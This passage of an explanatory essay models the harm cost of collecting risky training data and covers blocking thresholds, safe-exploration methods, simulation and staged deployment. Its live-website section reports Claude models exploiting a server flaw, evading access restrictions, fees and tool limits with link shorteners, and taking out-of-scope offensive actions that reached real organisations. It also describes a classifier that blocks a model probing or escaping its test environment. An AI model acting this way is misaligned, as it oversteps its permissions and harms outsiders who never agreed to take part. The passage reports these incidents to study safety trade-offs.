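Suppose the robot has to try an action to get a label, and each try has a probability q of causing harm. A label then costs c + qD. If q = 0.001, the cost per label rises from 1 to 11 and the best n falls to about 95,000, with about 95 harms in collection and 105 in deployment. A developer who ignored the risk and still collected 316,000 labels would cause 316 harms in collection and 32 in deployment, for a total of 348 instead of 200.

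At the best dataset size n, the labeling cost plus the expected harm during collection equals the expected damage in deployment. If labeling costs little, about half of the total harm should therefore occur during collection.

The severity of the harm has little effect on this. As D grows, the price of labels becomes negligible and n approaches √(Ta/q), which is 100,000 here. The total is then 200 harms, whether each is a broken vase or a death, because severity counts equally in collection and deployment. The developer can reduce that total only by making collection safer, learning more from each label or deploying less.

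Expected harm is much lower if the error falls exponentially, as it does when the learner can use binary search. If the error after n labels is exp(−n/a), the best n is a × ln(TD/(ac)), or about 207 labels when collection is safe. At a risk of 0.001 per label, the best n is about 183, with 0.2 expected harms in collection and deployment together. Before accepting 200 harms, a developer should check whether better-chosen questions would avoid most of them.

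### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows a or q before collecting data, but collecting half or twice the best number of labels raises the total cost by only 25%. A wrong guess about the shape of the curve matters more. If no candidate rule is exactly right, some error remains however many labels the developer collects, and a remaining error of 0.1% means 1,000 harms in a million decisions.

In the model, every label also has the same price and the same risk. In practice, an untrained agent causes harm often and a trained one rarely, so each further example of harm takes more hours of watching to collect, as in the Atari experiments. Harm may also be less severe in data collection than in deployment. If the developer pads the floor below the stairs, so that a fall in testing costs 100 instead of 10,000, the best n rises to about 302,000. The robot then falls about 300 times in testing,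 but the total cost drops by more than two thirds.

Adding up the harms from data collection and deployment makes sense when the harm is a broken vase, but less sense if the first harm destroys the only robot or if the people at risk during testing are not the ones who benefit later.

### Where to set the blocking threshold

A harm model can reduce the risk of data collection by blocking actions that look dangerous, but the developer has to choose the score above which an action is blocked. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for safe actions and 4 for harmful ones.

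| Block scores above | Harmful actions missed | Safe actions blocked | Chance of 20 safe actions in a row without a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 16% | 3% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 50% | 1 in a million |

The last column shows how false alarms interfere with learning. If the robot has to take 20 safe steps to reach the far end of a corridor, and a block at any step turns it back, it almost never gets there under a cautious threshold. It then learns nothing about the far end, including whether the model was right to block it.

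The two kinds of error also differ in how they get corrected. When the model misses a harmful action, the resulting harm goes into the training data, but blocking a safe action produces no evidence that the action was safe. The false alarm can therefore persist forever unless an oracle reviews it.

If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for a finished agent is simple. Let p be the probability of harm and s the cost of a needless stop. Blocking is worthwhile when pD is greater than (1 − p)s, which means when

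p > s/(D + s).

If a harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the developer should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. During training, a needless stop also loses information. If that information is worth as much as avoiding nine needless stops, the threshold rises to about 1%. It can therefore be rational to permit more risk in training than in deployment, provided that what the system learns in training carries over to deployment.

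Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, uses a classifier to block some actions in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier checks whether a model is aggressively trying to probe or escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm cuts the test run short, but the alert lets someone find and correct the mistake.

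### Safer ways to collect data

With the best n, the total cost in the model is 2√(TDa(c + qD)), so the better collection method is the one with the smaller a(c + qD). Cutting the risk per label from 0.001 to zero reduces c + qD from 11 to 1, which is worth doing unless the safer method needs more than 11 times as many labels to reach the same error.

**Growing a safe set.** SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from settings that the developer already knows to be safe and works outwards. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses it to tune the controller of a small drone, in these steps:

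1. Test a setting known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the result of every untested setting, with more uncertainty for settings unlike those already tested.
3. Treat a setting as safe only if the pessimistic end of its predicted range meets the safety requirement.
4. Among the safe settings, find those that might beat the best one so far and those that might enlarge the safe set. Test whichever of these is most uncertain, and return to step 2.

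If there are several constraints, a setting must pass all of them. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) writes the safe set after n tests as

S_n = all settings x for which u_n(x, j) ≤ J_max for every constraint j,

where u_n(x, j) is the upper end of the range that the Gaussian process predicts for constraint j.

Suppose a developer is tuning the vacuum cleaner's top speed, and its wobble must stay below 10. At 20 centimetres per second, the wobble is 4. The pessimistic prediction is a wobble of 8 at 25 centimetres per second and 13 at 30, so the robot may try 25 but not 30. If the wobble at 25 turns out to be 5, the pessimistic prediction for 30 might fall to 9, and the robot could try 30 next.

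SafeOpt can't normally cross a dangerous gap between safe settings. If speeds between 35 and 45 make the robot shake until it falls over but 50 is fine, SafeOpt will stop near 35 and never learn that 50 is safe. It also handles only problems in which one test doesn't change the conditions for the next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) explains that this restriction allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than reinforcement learning usually has. Tuning a speed setting meets the restriction, but a robot that has rolled to the edge of the stairs faces new dangers in its next test.

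**Learning from earlier violations.** *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) splits the agent into a task policy for earning reward and a recovery policy solely for reducing risk. A harm model estimates the chance that each proposed action will lead to a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The estimate gives less weight to harm further in the future. If a collision is certain in ten steps, the estimated risk now is 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.001 with a factor of 0.5. A larger factor therefore lets the agent detect danger earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too large, the model assigns high risk to so many states that its estimates barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

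The harm model first learns from recordings that include deliberate violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various spots and drove it at the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling the others, they steered the arm to the block and added random movements. They supplied 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but 1,000 also worked well. Performance dropped sharply without any recordings, but much less when the harm model learned only from them, so the first examples of harm were evidently far more useful than the later ones.

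When the recovery policy blocks an action and substitutes its own, the task policy sees the result of an action it didn't choose. If the robot proposes to roll towards the stairs and the recovery policy backs it away, recording only the backward move doesn't teach the task policy that its proposal was useless. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the proposed action with the actual result, so the task policy learns that proposing to roll forward doesn't move the robot forward. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely succeeded at its task.

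In most tasks, violations happened after the harm model had detected the danger and the recovery policy had taken control. An earlier warning or a better recovery policy would help with these failures, but more labels for the harm model probably would not.

A harm model trained on few examples can underestimate danger in the unfamiliar states that exploration reaches. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead train a model to err towards overestimating danger. They prove an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration, though small chances of failure can still add up over a long training run. They also analyse how this caution trades off against policy improvement. In the long run, their method's guaranteed rate of learning is no worse than that of standard reinforcement learning, but this guarantee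 doesn't limit the delay early on.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) generate a set of models of how the environment might behave, all consistent with the data. A policy counts as safe only if its expected cost is below the limit by a margin in every model. The agent then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that would take it through enough uncertain situations to learn something. Exploration ends when no safe policy would be informative enough.

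The proof requires enough models that at least one is close to the truth. If each model has a 1% chance of being close, it takes about 300 to be 95% confident that at least one is. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their smaller tests, and their main experiments used a sampling method that the proof doesn't cover, so those results are evidence that the idea works but don't demonstrate the guarantee. The method also must start with a policy known to be safe and, like SafeOpt, finds only policies it can reach through a chain of safe ones.

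They also tested a neural-network version, which has no guarantee, on a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. They first collected 25,000 steps (about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second) with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned over 75 episodes. The cost measured the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used the average of its models instead of requiring all of them to agree had higher costs during training.

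| Method | Harm during training | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | None with high probability, if the statistical model is right | Near the best setting reachable through safe ones |
| Recovery RL, six simulated tasks | 2 to 20 times more successes per violation than the next best method | Success rate similar to or above the next best method's on five tasks |
| Recovery RL, real robot arm | 3 times more successes per violation than the next best method | Clearly more successful than the two alternatives tested |
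| Conservative safety critics | Proven limit on the chance of failure at each iteration | Long-run learning rate no worse than standard |
| Sampling-based, pendulum | No violations | Reward of −185 to −196 |
| Sampling-based, pole on a cart | No violations in two variants; up to 0.03 over a limit of 1.5 in the third | Reward of −275 in all three |
| Sampling-based, race car | Average cost within the limit of 15 | Higher reward than the starting policy |

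The measures in the table differ too much to allow a ranking. Successes per violation can also hide the amount of damage. An agent with 1,000 successes and 50 violations has almost the same score as one with 100 successes and 5 violations, but it has done ten times as much harm.

The training figures also omit harm in the starting data. Thananjeyan and colleagues' ratios include only violations after learning begins, not the deliberate collisions in the recordings. In another set of simulated tests, Vignola and colleagues' method was safe in every training episode, but it started with data from a policy that may have been unsafe. These earlier harms belong in the collection term of the cost model. They may still be worth accepting, because a person can stage a collision slowly, against a soft obstacle, and use the recording to train many agents.

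### Tests on live websites

The same trade-off has come up in testing language models that can act on the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

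Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In the cost model's terms, the company stopped collecting a kind of data that carried a risk to outsiders.

The damage in these cases was small, but tests on the live internet had already gone worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without its normal cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the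 true rate for that test was probably between 11% and 35%. At such a rate, a few hundred runs would affect dozens of outsiders who never agreed to take part. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

Without live access, Anthropic loses information about how Claude behaves on websites that nobody built for a test. A mock website contains only the forms, fees and software flaws that its designers put there. Designers can now recreate the four behaviours Anthropic has reported, but a fifth may depend on a feature they wouldn't think to include. Anthropic also loses a direct way to measure how often harm occurs. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 live tasks without an incident to show that Claude does something harmful in fewer than one in 10,000 live tasks. The same number of mock tasks would support that claim only for the mock websites.

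Customers still use Claude on the real internet, so suspending live tests shifts to them some of the risk of encountering problems first. A problem that a live test would have caught may now first appear in ordinary use, where there are more runs and there may be nobody looking for it.

Researchers can use old records to recover some of the evidence lost to the suspension. After finding four incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases of similar severity. Researchers can also edit a transcript and see what the model does next. When they edited one to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged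 a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Researchers can study known situations this way without touching a real server, but they can't discover situations that no record contains.

### The case for simulation

In a simulator, q is zero and only the price of labels remains. But a model trained there makes extra errors wherever the simulator is wrong, and more simulated data doesn't remove them. Call the extra error rate b. With the original numbers and the same price per label, simulation costs about 632,000 + TDb, compared with 2.1 million for risky collection in the real world, so simulation is better if b is below about 0.015%, or one extra harm per 6,800 decisions.

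That standard is hard for a simulated house to meet, and harder for a simulated internet. But the developer can train the robot on stairs, cables and furniture in simulation, and keep the risky real trials for what the simulator handles badly, such as wet tiles. If most of the rule carries over to the real house, a is much smaller for what remains to be learned.

A simulation is also safe only if it is separate from the world. All four cybersecurity incidents happened in tests that an outside partner of Anthropic had built. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A developer who assumes that q is zero will probably run far more tests, with fewer safeguards, than one who knows the tests are live, so even a small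 chance that the simulation is not isolated can lead to a lot of harm.

### The case for staged deployment

A developer can also release an agent to a few users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an unknown hazard causes one harm per 1,000 decisions. Releasing the agent for a million decisions at once would lead to about 1,000 harms if nobody intervened. Suppose instead that the first stage has 1,000 decisions, the second 10,000 and the third 100,000, and the developer stops after any stage with a harm. The first stage has a 37% chance of passing without a harm, but the second has almost none. On average, the hazard would cause about five harms before the developer stopped.

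The stages are unlikely to reveal rarer hazards. A hazard that occurs once in a million decisions has about a 90% chance of going unseen through all three stages. The stages also fail if harm takes longer to appear than a stage lasts, or if the first users differ from later ones. For example, a robot tested in single-storey flats may have an excellent record without having learned to handle stairs.

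Staging has a second advantage if the agent keeps learning after deployment, which the calculation above assumed it does not. If every harm is visible when it happens, each decision in deployment also supplies a label, and the error keeps falling. With the numbers above, the developer should collect about 9,000 risky labels before release instead of 95,000. This leads to about 9 harms in collection and 47 in deployment, compared with 200 in total when learning stops at deployment. The developer should deploy roughly when an ordinary decision is no more dangerous than another trial. This reverses the usual advice to finish learning first, but it depends on noticing every harm and correcting the model immediately.

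*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a formal version of such caution, in which the agent's total performance must stay at least as good as that of a trusted baseline policy. If the new policy has cleaned 200 more tiles than the old one would have, it can then clean up to 200 fewer while experimenting. This protects the owner from a long run of poor results, but it still allows one very bad experiment if earlier gains offset it, just as safe episodes could offset unsafe ones in the signed violation.

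AI companies use a looser form of staging. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first, and have slowed some releases and paused some training, though neither company is stopping. Selected partners can report problems quickly, but they are probably more careful than the public, so their experience may be poor evidence about misuse or neglect.

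### The case for not deploying

If each decision the agent makes is worth v, deployment is worthwhile only if Tv is greater than the total cost. Rearranging the cost formula gives

T > 4Da(c + qD)/v².

Suppose the agent would replace people who cause one harm per 1,000 decisions. At D = 10,000, a harmless agent would save an average of 10 per decision, so v = 10. With the original numbers, risky data collection is worthwhile only if the agent will make more than 44,000 decisions. Over 44,000 decisions, the people would cause 44 harms. The agent would cause 20 in collection and 22 in deployment, and the labels would cost as much as two more harms. A developer with one building to clean should probably leave the job to people, while one with a million buildings may have good reason to collect the data.

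The same comparison is a reason not to refuse every risk. Over a million decisions, the people in this example would cause 1,000 harms and the agent about 200, so not deploying the agent would mean accepting about 800 more harms. If the job would otherwise go undone, as with cleaning a floor, there may be no such harm to prevent, and v can be much smaller. If v is 1, the break-even point rises to 4.4 million decisions.

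Waiting can also be better than either option. If the developer expects a new method to cut q tenfold within a year, the threshold for T falls from 44,000 to 8,000 decisions. The developer then has to weigh the prototype accidents that waiting would prevent against the harm people would cause during that year. And if one accident could end the project, or injure someone who never agreed to the test, a favourable average is not enough reason to begin.
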